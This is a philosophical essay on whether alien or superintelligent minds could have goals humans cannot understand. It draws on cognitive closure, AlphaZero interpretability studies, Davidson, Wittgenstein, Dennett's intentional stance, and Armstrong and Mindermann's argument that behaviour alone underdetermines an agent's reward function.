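In the 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit *cognitive closure*. In his definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if the concepts it can form are not enough to grasp it.

McGinn treats minds as biological products, like bodies, with different strengths and blind spots. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and we can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. He sees no reason to expect that humans can understand everything. He also imagines a mind that can form only ideas copied from its perceptions, as David Hume thought ours did. It could never understand atoms, so much of the physical world would permanently puzzle it, although it might notice that there was something to explain.

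He then argues that humans are in this position with respect to consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain, *P*, explains consciousness, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. We could discover *P* only by examining our own experience or by studying the brain.
3. Examining our experience does not show us how it depends on the brain.
4. Studying the brain shows us objects and processes in space, and nothing of that kind could make it clear why there is experience.
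5. Inference from what we observe in the brain does not help, because we need only further physical properties to explain physical observations.
6. We are therefore cognitively closed to *P*.

Premises 4 and 5 are the most doubtful. To support premise 4, McGinn asks readers to think of anything they could perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts they will fail. But people in 1700 would also have failed to think of anything in matter that could explain life. McGinn mentions that John Locke concluded the true science of matter would always be beyond us, and accepts that Locke now appears to have been wrong. To support premise 5, McGinn says we got the concept of a molecule by imagining smaller versions of things we can see, and doubts that even freer kinds of inference would lead us to *P*. But physicists have formed concepts, such as electron spin, that are not small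 versions of anything visible.

McGinn supports his case with Nagel's example of the bat. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of sonar. We cannot understand such a theory, because we would need a concept of that experience, which we cannot have. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* objects that McGinn seems to use *P* in different senses, though he introduces it as a general property that underlies consciousness. A chemist can understand how molecules produce smells without having smelled every one of them. Similarly, we might learn how brains in general produce experience and still have no concept of the bat's.

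*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) makes a different objection. A theory might seem baffling to us even though we could state and use it. Many physicists would describe quantum mechanics this way. If McGinn has shown only that no explanation of consciousness would *feel* satisfying, we might still be able to find the right one.

Suppose, though, that humans cannot form a concept of at least one property. An agent that had the concept could then want as much of that property as possible, and no human could say what it wanted. Studying the agent for longer would not help. McGinn says that the properties of experience we cannot grasp are simple rather than complex, and that even much more intelligent descendants would not solve the mind–body problem if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection.

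If we again set aside instrumental goals, this would be a counterexample to the strong conclusion, that no agent's goals can be wholly alien. It would weaken step 5 less, because we would still understand the agent's repairs to its collectors unless it also used the closed concept to decide when or how to make them.

### Chimpanzees and quantum theory

The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that some aspects of reality may be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees, arguing that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection also produced people who understand a good deal about black holes, so we cannot infer our limits from our origins.

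The comparison assumes that a more advanced mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a chimpanzee's, which may be wrong. A chimpanzee is far from being able to learn quantum theory, since it cannot read a textbook, follow a long proof or write down a result to use next week. If those abilities make it possible to learn almost any subject, humans differ in kind from chimpanzees, but a mind more intelligent than ours might only be faster.

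There may be a further threshold in understanding that humans have not crossed, and we might be no better at imagining what lies beyond it than a chimpanzee is at imagining algebra. The comparison with animals shows that minds can have limits they know nothing about, but not that human minds have such limits.

Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2012) cites the science writer Michael Chorost, who asks how one would explain the purpose of scientific records to people who had never come across reading or writing. An old civilisation might have made several advances as large as literacy, and Centauri Dreams suggests that we might lack the neural structures to follow its thinking. However, people who grow up without writing can learn to read with the same kind of brain as everyone else, so the example is better evidence that teaching can overcome a huge difference in culture.

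### The ocean in Solaris

Fiction has more detailed examples of minds that people fail to understand. Centauri Dreams recommends *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by the Strugatsky brothers in which aliens visit six places on Earth, unseen, and leave strange objects behind, such as pins that give off coloured sparks when squeezed. Nobody can work out what the objects are for, but the characters have very little evidence because the aliens have gone. The objects may also have an ordinary explanation, since the title suggests that they are litter.

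In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists have far more evidence. An ocean covers almost all of a planet that orbits two suns. Astronomers calculate that the planet will eventually fall into one of the suns, but later measurements show that its orbit is not changing as predicted, and they conclude that the ocean is controlling it. The ocean also builds gigantic structures. Some copy objects that people bring near, while others seem to embody complicated mathematics before they collapse. After more than a century of research, scientists have catalogued these structures in great detail but cannot explain any of them. The ocean then produces living copies of people whom the crew of a research station remember, including the narrator's dead wife. The crew cannot tell whether these are a gift, an experiment, an attack or an accident.

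Controlling the orbit looks very much like a need, since the ocean would presumably be destroyed if the planet fell into a sun. If this interpretation is right, the weak conclusion holds for the ocean, because some of its behaviour can be explained. Every attempt to explain its other works has failed. If they serve final goals that no human could grasp, the ocean is a counterexample to the strong conclusion. The scientists cannot infer what the structures are for from the fact that the ocean obeys physical law and looks after itself.

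But Lem's story cannot establish that such a mind is possible. It describes people who fail to understand the ocean, but they might have succeeded with another century of research. Some of the scientists in the novel also doubt that the ocean thinks at all. If they are right, the structures may have causes but no reasons that people could fail to understand. A defender of the strong conclusion could then say that the ocean's only known goal is a familiar one.

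### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that humans have the kind of limits Rees describes. In an interview with Nautilus, he contrasts human knowledge with the knowledge that evolution stores in genes. Genes can record only things that affected whether they spread, so no gene carries information about quasars. Humans can create explanations about anything, including things that made no difference to our ancestors. Deutsch calls all beings that can create new explanations "people", wherever they live, and says they are like us "in the most important way". On this view, aliens could not have a higher kind of understanding than ours.

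According to Scientific American, Deutsch thinks that accepting Rees's view would be a return to magical explanations, such as attributing natural events to the whims of gods. Brett Hall, who shares Deutsch's outlook, applies the same reasoning to aliens in *It’s Mind Blowing That Our Minds Can’t Be Blown* (Naval, 2021). He says that supposing we might be unable to understand them is logically equivalent to saying that God exists and is beyond our comprehension. In the same conversation, the investor Naval Ravikant adds that aliens would live under the same physical laws as we do. He believes that a human mind can absorb any idea, given enough time and effort.

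Hall has a point about method, since "it is incomprehensible" explains nothing, and scientists who accepted it as an answer would stop looking for a better one. But the statement could still be true, and its truth wouldn't require anything supernatural. McGinn insists that the property he calls *P* is entirely natural, and that a mind able to grasp it would find the link between brain and consciousness no more remarkable than the link between the liver and bile. Chimpanzees cannot understand lasers, but this doesn't make lasers supernatural. Chimpanzees also live under the same physical laws as physicists, so Ravikant's observation about shared laws does not show that we could understand aliens.

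One of Deutsch's own examples suggests that the laws of physics would be of limited use in understanding an agent's behaviour. In another conversation with Naval, he imagines aliens trying to understand why many laboratories keep bottles of champagne in a fridge. The bottle, the fridge and the people all obey the laws of physics. An alien who knew only those laws could calculate the champagne's temperature, but would have to learn about hope and celebration to understand why nobody had drunk it.

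### From computing to understanding

The novelist Greg Egan, a former programmer, gives a more precise reason to think that all minds capable of abstract reasoning can understand the same things. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he compares them to Turing-complete computers, which can all do the same calculations given enough time and memory. Egan says his 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time, if he were willing to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that we could likewise come to grips with whatever aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation told us, given enough patience and "a very large notebook", though they might think faster and know far more.

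Mindplex's *The Astonishing Vastness of Mind Space* (2023) takes the opposite view to Egan's. It represents a superintelligence as the sum of a set of magnified human abilities and an unknown "alien extra", *X*. On Egan's view, *X* would be zero.

One reader of the interview objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by the same argument they should understand us. This seems unfair to Egan, who was talking only about beings that have mastered abstract reasoning. Another reader pointed out that understanding requires us to hold many things in mind at once. A notebook can store as much as we like, but we can look at only a page or two at a time, and some relationships may be clear only to someone who can see all the pages together.

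A person can also carry out a calculation without understanding it. AlphaZero, a chess program that the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, uses a neural network to assess positions. A network of its size performs roughly 1.5 billion multiplications for each position. A clerk who did one multiplication every ten seconds, without a break, would need nearly 500 years to assess one position. He would then have AlphaZero's assessment, but he might still not know how a knight moves. Turing completeness guarantees that he can get the assessment, but not that he will understand it.

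Egan could reply that an intelligent clerk would do more than multiply. The clerk could move a pawn, repeat the calculation and see how the final result changed. He could also look for patterns in the intermediate results and name them. Over centuries, he might learn a great deal about chess. This describes well how people come to understand complicated things, but it works only if the calculation contains patterns that a person can recognise and use, which Egan's comparison does not guarantee.

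The comparison also doesn't answer McGinn. If we lack a concept of the bat's experience, a complete simulation of its brain on paper would not give us one. Egan seems to accept something close to this, since he says in the full interview that we might struggle to relate to most people's subjective experience in the future. He is more confident about scientific ideas, and remarks that plenty of card games have more complicated rules than tensor calculus. His argument is therefore most convincing when applied to reasons that an alien could teach us in small steps, each using only concepts we already had.

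### A reason a trillion bits long

Even a reason made entirely of familiar concepts might be too long. Suppose the agent at the star shuts its collectors every ninth day for a reason that takes 10<sup>12</sup> bits to state. People take in speech at about 40 bits a second, so a listener would need

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{40\ \text{bits per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 800\ \text{years}.$$

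Someone who listened day and night for 80 years would hear about a tenth of it. As ordinary text, it would fill about 140,000 books of 300 pages each.

This reason is not opaque, because a human who lived for a thousand years and had Egan's notebook could work through it. But no actual human could, so the difference between a very long reason and an opaque one might not matter much to the astronomers.

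A thousand people could split the statement equally and finish in less than ten months. Each would then understand one part, and somebody would have to put the parts together. This would be easy if each part had a short summary, as the chapters of a history book do, but impossible if every detail in one part mattered to every other part.

The 800 years are necessary only if the statement has no shorter version. The first trillion binary digits of π take a trillion bits to write out, but a program of a few lines can generate them all. Most long strings have no such short version because, as with rankings of outcomes, there are far too few short descriptions to cover them all. Fewer than one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

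A reason can be short, however, even when the evidence for it is long and random. Suppose the agent has recorded a trillion coin tosses and shuts its collectors because heads came up more often than tails. The evidence is a trillion bits long and has no shorter version, but anyone can follow the reason. The reason itself would need a trillion bits only if the agent combined its evidence in a way that no summary captures. We could still say truthfully that it "consulted its records", but that would not explain why the records favoured a shutdown. Nothing in physics rules out such an agent, since the Bekenstein bound allows a kilogram of matter to store far more than a trillion bits. We do not know whether agents would often have reasons like this, and an agent that had to act quickly might prefer shorter ones.

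### The weather as a mind

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it. His best-known example is a rule for colouring a grid of squares one row at a time. The first row has a single black square. The colour of every later square depends on the three nearest squares in the row above. If the left-hand one is white, the new square is black when either of the other two is black. If the left-hand one is black, the new square is black only when both of the others are white.

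This rule produces a pattern that looks random in the middle. The only known general method for finding the colour of the middle square in the millionth row is to work through the rows, which involves hundreds of billions of squares. A slightly different rule makes a square black when exactly one of the two squares diagonally above it is black. Its pattern is regular, and a person can find the colour of any square in the millionth row by comparing about twenty binary digits. The first rule appears to have no similar short cut, but nobody has proved this.

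If the agent at the star used the first rule to decide when to shut its collectors, nobody could predict shutdowns far in the future without a great deal of computing. But we could state the rule in a few sentences and check every shutdown against it. Irreducibility makes behaviour hard to predict, but doesn't by itself make it hard to explain. We would still need a separate explanation of why the agent used the rule.

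Wolfram counts swirling patterns on a planet as alien intelligence on the basis of what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any others, including those in a human brain. He also applies the principle to the Earth's weather, though he says there is no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to it. He thinks some human concepts apply more widely than others. A dog might share our idea of excitement, but it is not clear what excitement would be for a storm.

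The weather seems better described as having no mind than as having an opaque one. Like the swirls, a storm selects no actions, so it has no reasons that we could fail to understand. If it drifts off course, it doesn't try to return. We also understand storms fairly well, as we do other physical processes, through equations for air, heat and water. That account seems to leave out only a purpose, and we have no evidence that storms have one.

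Wolfram could reply that this only shows how hard it is for us to recognise purposes unlike ours. That may be true, but the reply applies equally to every waterfall and candle flame, and it makes "intelligence" a poor guide to which things are agents. His principle does matter to the debate about Egan. If the weather can compute anything that a brain can, yet understands nothing, then being able to compute anything is not enough for understanding. Something else about human minds must make the difference, and Egan's comparison with computers does not identify it or show whether other minds might have more of it.

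### What chess programs know

Chess offers some evidence about whether people can understand a mind, or something like one, that is far better than they are at a difficult task. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within a day it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. By Ted Sanders's count, it lost only 24 of the 1,200 games they played.

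Sanders argues that AlphaZero nevertheless turned out to be mostly comprehensible. It rediscovered openings that people have played for centuries. Like human players, it controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses, but more consistently. Experts can make sense of most of its moves, and many of the puzzling ones become clear after playing through a few variations. He thinks the main lessons for human players were to push the pawn on the edge of the king's side a little more often and to be less afraid of giving up pawns to restrict an opponent.

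He makes clear that his standard for comprehension is fairly low. An expert comprehends a move if they can give reasons why it is among the best candidates, even if they cannot say why AlphaZero preferred it to the second-best move. But that preference is often what makes AlphaZero stronger than the expert.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) recorded the activity in AlphaZero's network as it processed chess positions, at different layers and stages of training. They then tested whether a simple formula could recover human concepts from that activity, such as which side had more material or how safe the king was. It could for many concepts, and it did so better as training went on. AlphaZero had apparently developed many of the ideas that human players use without being taught them.

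This method can find only the concepts that researchers think of testing. A test for king safety, for example, would not reveal any ideas in the network that no human has had. Sanders acknowledges that the network computes many quantities nobody understands. Even if a formula recovers a concept, the program may not use that concept to choose moves.

In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for patterns that were important in its own games but uncommon in human ones, and kept those they could teach to another version of the network. They then gave four leading grandmasters chess puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than they had on the first ones.

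This gives Deutsch and Egan some support, because it suggests that people can learn some ideas that a machine found before any human did. But four players are a very small sample, and a grandmaster can find the right move without grasping the program's reason for it. Schut and colleagues also discarded ideas that they could not teach to another network, so the experiment shows that some of AlphaZero's new ideas are learnable, but not how many.

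Chess may also be an unusually easy case. A commenter on Sanders's post suggested comparing games of increasing richness. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, and people understand perfect play completely. Chess has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions, and experts can mostly follow how the best programs play. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup>, and programs overturned more of what people believed about how to play it. If the trend continued, a superintelligence's strategies in the real world might be much stranger than AlphaZero's. But three games are weak evidence of a trend, and people did learn the new go moves.

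Perfect chess can be stranger than AlphaZero's play. Computers have worked out the best move in every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these positions the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. For long stretches, even strong players cannot see that it is making progress. Anyone can check that each move belongs to the shortest win, but nobody has found a plan that summarises the hundreds of moves. This may be the closest thing we have to a real example of a reason too long for a human to follow, although it comes from an exhaustive table of positions, which has no mind.

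All this evidence is about how AlphaZero pursued its goal, because everyone knew from the start that it was trying to win. If someone had secretly trained it to move its king to the far corner of the board instead, the grandmasters would probably have found many of its moves baffling, even though that goal is simple enough to explain in one sentence.

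## Whether goals can be read from behaviour

Unlike the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero, astronomers watching the agent at the star would have to work out its goal from its behaviour. Some philosophers hold that this must be possible with any real agent, because part of having beliefs and goals is being open to interpretation. If they are right, no mind is opaque, and defenders of step 5 (the claim that humans can understand what agents do to meet their needs) don't need to appeal to physics.

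### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he objects to the idea that two groups could think so differently that neither could express the other's thoughts. He starts from what he calls radical interpretation, the task of making sense of a speaker when we know neither what their words mean nor what they believe.

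Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each.) Either he has mistaken the boat or he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second is more likely. You work out what he means by assuming that he believes something true. With a complete stranger, you would have to do this for every sentence at once.

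The argument then runs as follows:

1. Anything that speaks a language has many detailed beliefs and intentions.
2. We can attribute such detailed beliefs to a speaker only if we can translate the speaker's words.
3. We can begin to translate only by assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true, as far as we can judge. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.
4. Anyone we succeed in interpreting will therefore agree with us about most things.
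5. A speaker whose concepts were wholly unlike ours would have a language that was mostly true but that we could not translate.
6. We do not understand what "true" means, as applied to a language, apart from translation.
7. So we can make no sense of such a speaker.

Step 6 relies on a test that the logician Alfred Tarski proposed for any theory of truth. For every sentence of the language it covers, the theory must imply a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the sentence into the language of the theory.

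Davidson questions whether we could identify an untranslatable language through an intermediary. Suppose we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian. We would then have to wonder whether we had translated their Saturnian correctly.

Even if every step is sound, the argument gives little support to the strong conclusion that no agent's goals can be wholly alien. The charity in step 3 concerns beliefs, and Bostrom's sand counter could share nearly all of our beliefs. Davidson also declines to infer that all speakers share a single way of thinking. He says that if we cannot make sense of two schemes being different, we cannot make sense of their being the same either.

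### Translating without understanding

Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, describes Nagel's reply to Davidson in the 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Nagel took Davidson to hold that whatever exists must be something humans could conceive of, and called this a form of idealism that at first sight seems "crazily self-important". He compares us with people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They could never grasp many of the truths we can, and some other beings might grasp truths that we never could.

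Edward objects that Nagel shows only why his own view is intuitive, and never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. The objection is fair, but step 6 can also be challenged on its own terms. Tarski's test applies to a theory that we state in our language. It implies that we could not state a theory of truth for a language we cannot translate, but the speakers might still be able to state one in theirs. Our inability to state one is a limit of our vocabulary, and does not show that they have no such language.

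Edward then defends Davidson with a different example. A chess player resigns because the opponent can force checkmate in four moves. A child who knows the rules asks why. Both players explain, using only words the child knows, and demonstrate on the board, but the explanation is too complicated for the child ever to follow. Davidson could accept that superior beings make true statements like this, which we could translate into English but never understand.

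This may clear Davidson of idealism, but it makes his argument useless against the possibility of opaque minds. An agent could pass every test of translation and still act for reasons that no human could follow. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) attacks a different step in the argument, using Davidson's own work to argue that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language were translatable.

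### Wittgenstein's lion

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." People often quote this remark, from what used to be Part II of his *Philosophical Investigations*, to argue that some minds are opaque to us. Maden (2026), in *Wittgenstein*, for example, applies it to signals from space. On this popular reading, language gets its meaning from a way of life, so we might never understand messages from creatures whose lives were different enough from ours.

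Scholars disagree about what Wittgenstein meant by his remark about a talking lion, and Sandis (2025), in *Understanding the Lion for Real*, calls its reception "incredibly muddled". Some critics take it as a claim about animals and answer that zoologists already understand a good deal of what lions communicate. Schroeder (2018), in *God, Lions, and Englishwomen*, reviews several other readings. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought a lion's life is too unlike ours for any noise it made to count as speech, so a talking lion in a story is a human being in the shape of a lion. Hanjo Glock thought lions might have a language of growls and roars that we could never learn. Schroeder replies that this contradicts Wittgenstein's own view, similar to Davidson's, that we could not call noises a language unless we could learn to understand them.

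Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein's remark about the lion concerns understanding the lion rather than its language. When a male lion takes over a pride, he may kill the cubs that other males have fathered. If this puzzles you, hearing him announce it beforehand would hardly help. In an earlier manuscript, Wittgenstein followed the remark by saying that even if someone expressed everything "within him", we would not necessarily understand him. Elsewhere he describes a traveller who masters the language of a strange country and still does not understand the people.

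Schroeder's reading fits the manuscripts best, and on that reading the remark gives little support to the idea of minds we cannot understand. The traveller may come to understand the people after living among them for twenty years. Zoologists can also explain why lions kill cubs. Lionesses that lose their cubs become fertile again sooner, so the new male fathers more offspring. The lion presumably doesn't know this, so his announcement would have left out the most useful part of the explanation.

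### Dennett's Martians

The agent at the star has sent no messages, so a method that works without language would be more useful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers one in *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in enough detail from the intentional stance really does have beliefs and desires.

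The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that this makes belief depend on the observer. If Martians could predict every human movement from the motions of particles, they would no more need the intentional stance to understand us than an engineer needs it to understand a thermostat. It would then seem that, from their point of view, we have no beliefs.

Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. But he could have placed the order using countless other motions, and the market would have responded in much the same way. Someone who doesn't know what all these motions have in common has missed a pattern in the world. Dennett also imagines a human and a Martian competing to predict what follows a telephone call. On the phone, a woman asks her husband,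 who is bringing his boss home to dinner, to buy a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating the whole journey, including every near-collision on the way.

Like Deutsch's aliens with the champagne, Martians who used only physics would not know that anyone wanted wine. The example also shows a gap in Dennett's argument for explicability. He says that the patterns exist whether or not anyone looks for them. If so, an agent's behaviour could have a pattern that only an interpreter with more concepts than ours could find. The agent would have beliefs and goals by Dennett's definition, but we could not identify them.

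Dennett considers marvellous, invulnerable beings that do not communicate, predict or observe, and writes, "I cannot see what would lead us to call them intelligent". But this excludes only beings that do none of these things, and an opaque mind might do all of them. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore examine a more radical view that Dennett sketched later, that beliefs and desires strictly speaking do not exist, though in practice we cannot do without talking about them. On that view, the agent at the star has no reasons at all, whether hidden from us or understandable to us.

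### A goal for every behaviour

The intentional stance also gives correct predictions about things that plainly have no goals. Dennett points out that we could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that the lectern will not move.

The trick works for anything. Let *h*\* be everything a thing actually does, and define a utility function over possible histories *h*:

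$$U(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h = h^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. A candle, for example, maximises one that gives 1 to burning exactly as it burned and 0 to anything else. If "it has goals" means only that some utility function fits its behaviour, then everything has goals, and we learn nothing about a thing by saying that it has them.

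Dennett answers that we gain no predictive power by treating the lectern as an agent, since we already knew it would do nothing and chose its desires to match. Knowing a chess player's goal does help us predict moves, and we can roughly estimate how much. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a record of 40 moves takes 40 log<sub>2</sub> 30 ≈ 196 bits. A utility function made to fit those moves must contain all 196 bits. Dennett guesses that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical position are worth considering. If we know that the player wants to win and will choose one of these six, the record takes only 40 log<sub>2</sub> 6 ≈ 103 bits, which saves about 93 bits per game. We also have to describe the rules and a method for finding good moves, but only once. A goal is therefore not empty if it shortens the description of a great deal of behaviour.

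### Three descriptions of the same acts

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify its real goal.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a computer program watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function, a score for each thing the agent might do. Researchers already knew that some ambiguities arise in doing this, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two kinds. One kind is harmless. For example, multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change how the agent behaves. The other is more serious, because the same behaviour may be the best possible under two quite different reward functions. An observer can often tell these functions apart by watching the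 agent in other surroundings, provided that the agent always does what is best by its own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that proviso. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever turns the agent's wants into actions, including all its mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = *p*(*R*), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

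Suppose the agent at the star cleans its collectors whenever they get dusty. Let *R* give 1 point for cleaning a dusty collector and 0 for leaving it. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Points for cleaning | Points for leaving | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, with goal *R* | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score | cleans |
| Perverse, with goal −*R* | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score | cleans |
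| Habitual, with no goal | 0 | 0 | follows the rule "if dusty, clean" | cleans |

The perverse agent hates clean collectors and always does what it likes least. More observations will not help an observer choose between the three descriptions, because all three fit the same behaviour in every situation. Dennett was not much worried by rival interpretations of complicated creatures. He compared the problem to breaking a code, where a longer message is less likely to have a second solution. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the rival interpretations remain.

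To see whether simplicity helps, they measure a description by *K*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. To turn a competent agent into a perverse one, a programmer adds two minus signs, so

$$K(-p,-R) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where *c* is a small constant. The habitual description does equally well. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can run them to get the policy and then call the policy a habit, which again adds only a few lines. This applies to the chess player too. "It wants to win" shortens the record of its games, but so does "it has a habit of playing the moves that someone who wanted to win would play".

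For real people, who are partly irrational, the rule of preferring the shortest description may favour the wrong one instead of producing a tie. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the description we would consider reasonable is longer than its rivals, because it must say exactly how irrational a person is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full description would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a description's length depends on the programming language used, and that one could contrive a language in which the reasonable description is the shortest.

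### Whether energy use breaks the tie

The three descriptions predict the same acts, so they predict the same energy use. The agent burns the same amount of fuel cleaning a collector whether it likes or hates the collector. Computation time doesn't distinguish the descriptions either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the habitual description takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself, and that the same is true of the other two with a suitable program.

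The heat given off by the agent's thinking does not reliably distinguish the three cases. If they are three descriptions of one machine, the heat is the same in each. If they are three different machines, the heat may differ for many reasons, but the minus signs need not contribute to the difference, because changing a sign loses no information and so the Landauer bound sets no minimum heat for it.

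People often treat cost as evidence all the same. Suppose the agent could break up small moons to build collectors, but instead spends energy keeping most of them in stable orbits. It seems to value the moons. A common model in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that agents choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

$$\frac{P(\text{keep})}{P(\text{break up})} = e^{\beta\,(U_{\text{keep}} - U_{\text{break up}})}.$$

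Here *U* is the net value of each option to the agent, and *β* measures how reliably the agent chooses what it values. If it keeps nine moons out of ten and breaks up the other, *β* times the difference in value between keeping a moon and breaking it up is ln 9, or about 2.2. With *β* = 1, the agent values keeping a moon 2.2 units more than breaking it up. With *β* = 0.1, it chooses carelessly, and the difference is 22 units. With *β* = −1, it values breaking up a moon 2.2 units more than keeping it, but usually does the opposite of what it wants. The choices determine only the product of *β* and the difference in value, so to learn what the agent values, we have to assume something about how well it chooses.

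Even a competent agent's spending is informative only if it would rather have kept the energy, as Gallow's argument about costs implies.

### Reasons to assume efficiency

Physics can provide some evidence of skill. An engine that runs between 600 K and 300 K can turn at most half its heat into work. If the agent's engines reached 49 per cent, something would very likely have shaped them for that task. We could then rule out an agent that acted at random, but not the perverse agent or the habitual one, since both also build excellent engines.

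Dennett says that the intentional stance works on people because evolution shaped us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. Selection does favour efficient behaviour, but it acts on what creatures do, whatever their goals. An animal that longed to die, but always chose the worst means to that end, would eat, hide from predators and raise its young exactly as an animal that wanted to live would. Some researchers suggest treating apparent mistakes as the best a creature could do with limited computing power in the surroundings where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely hard to do in practice, and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution favours.

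A more direct answer is that the perverse agent is the competent agent, misleadingly described. We defined a goal as a result that an agent selects its actions to bring about. The agent that supposedly hates clean collectors selects its actions to produce them, so clean collectors are its goal, whatever we call its scores. The habitual agent may not select anything, in which case it is not an agent.

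This deals with perfect perversity by definition, but it doesn't cover the ordinary cases where people fail to do what they want. A man who smokes every day may want to smoke, or he may want to stop and lack the self-control, so his smoking alone doesn't show that he wants to. If we allow for weakness of will in people, we have to allow that an alien might also have weaknesses, and we wouldn't know which of its acts to count as lapses.

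We might learn more about an agent's goals by looking inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, whose excellent hand loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he does hold them. The two goals are exact opposites but lead to the same act. If we could read her reasoning, we could see whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But we would first have to know which of her internal states stood for cards and which for Bob, and that is another problem of interpretation.

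Researchers who want to infer goals from behaviour alone therefore have to build in assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one promising attempt, in which a program starts from the assumption that a person is nearly rational and then adjusts to the person's systematic errors. Davidson's principle of charity and Dennett's rule that we should attribute the desires a creature ought to have are assumptions of the same kind. Davidson says that we must be charitable if we want to understand others. That may be true, but it does not guarantee that the resulting interpretation is correct.

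People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions probably work because people have similar brains. Astronomers who applied them to the agent at the star might all agree that it loved its moons, but their agreement would be weak evidence because they would all be relying on assumptions suited to humans.
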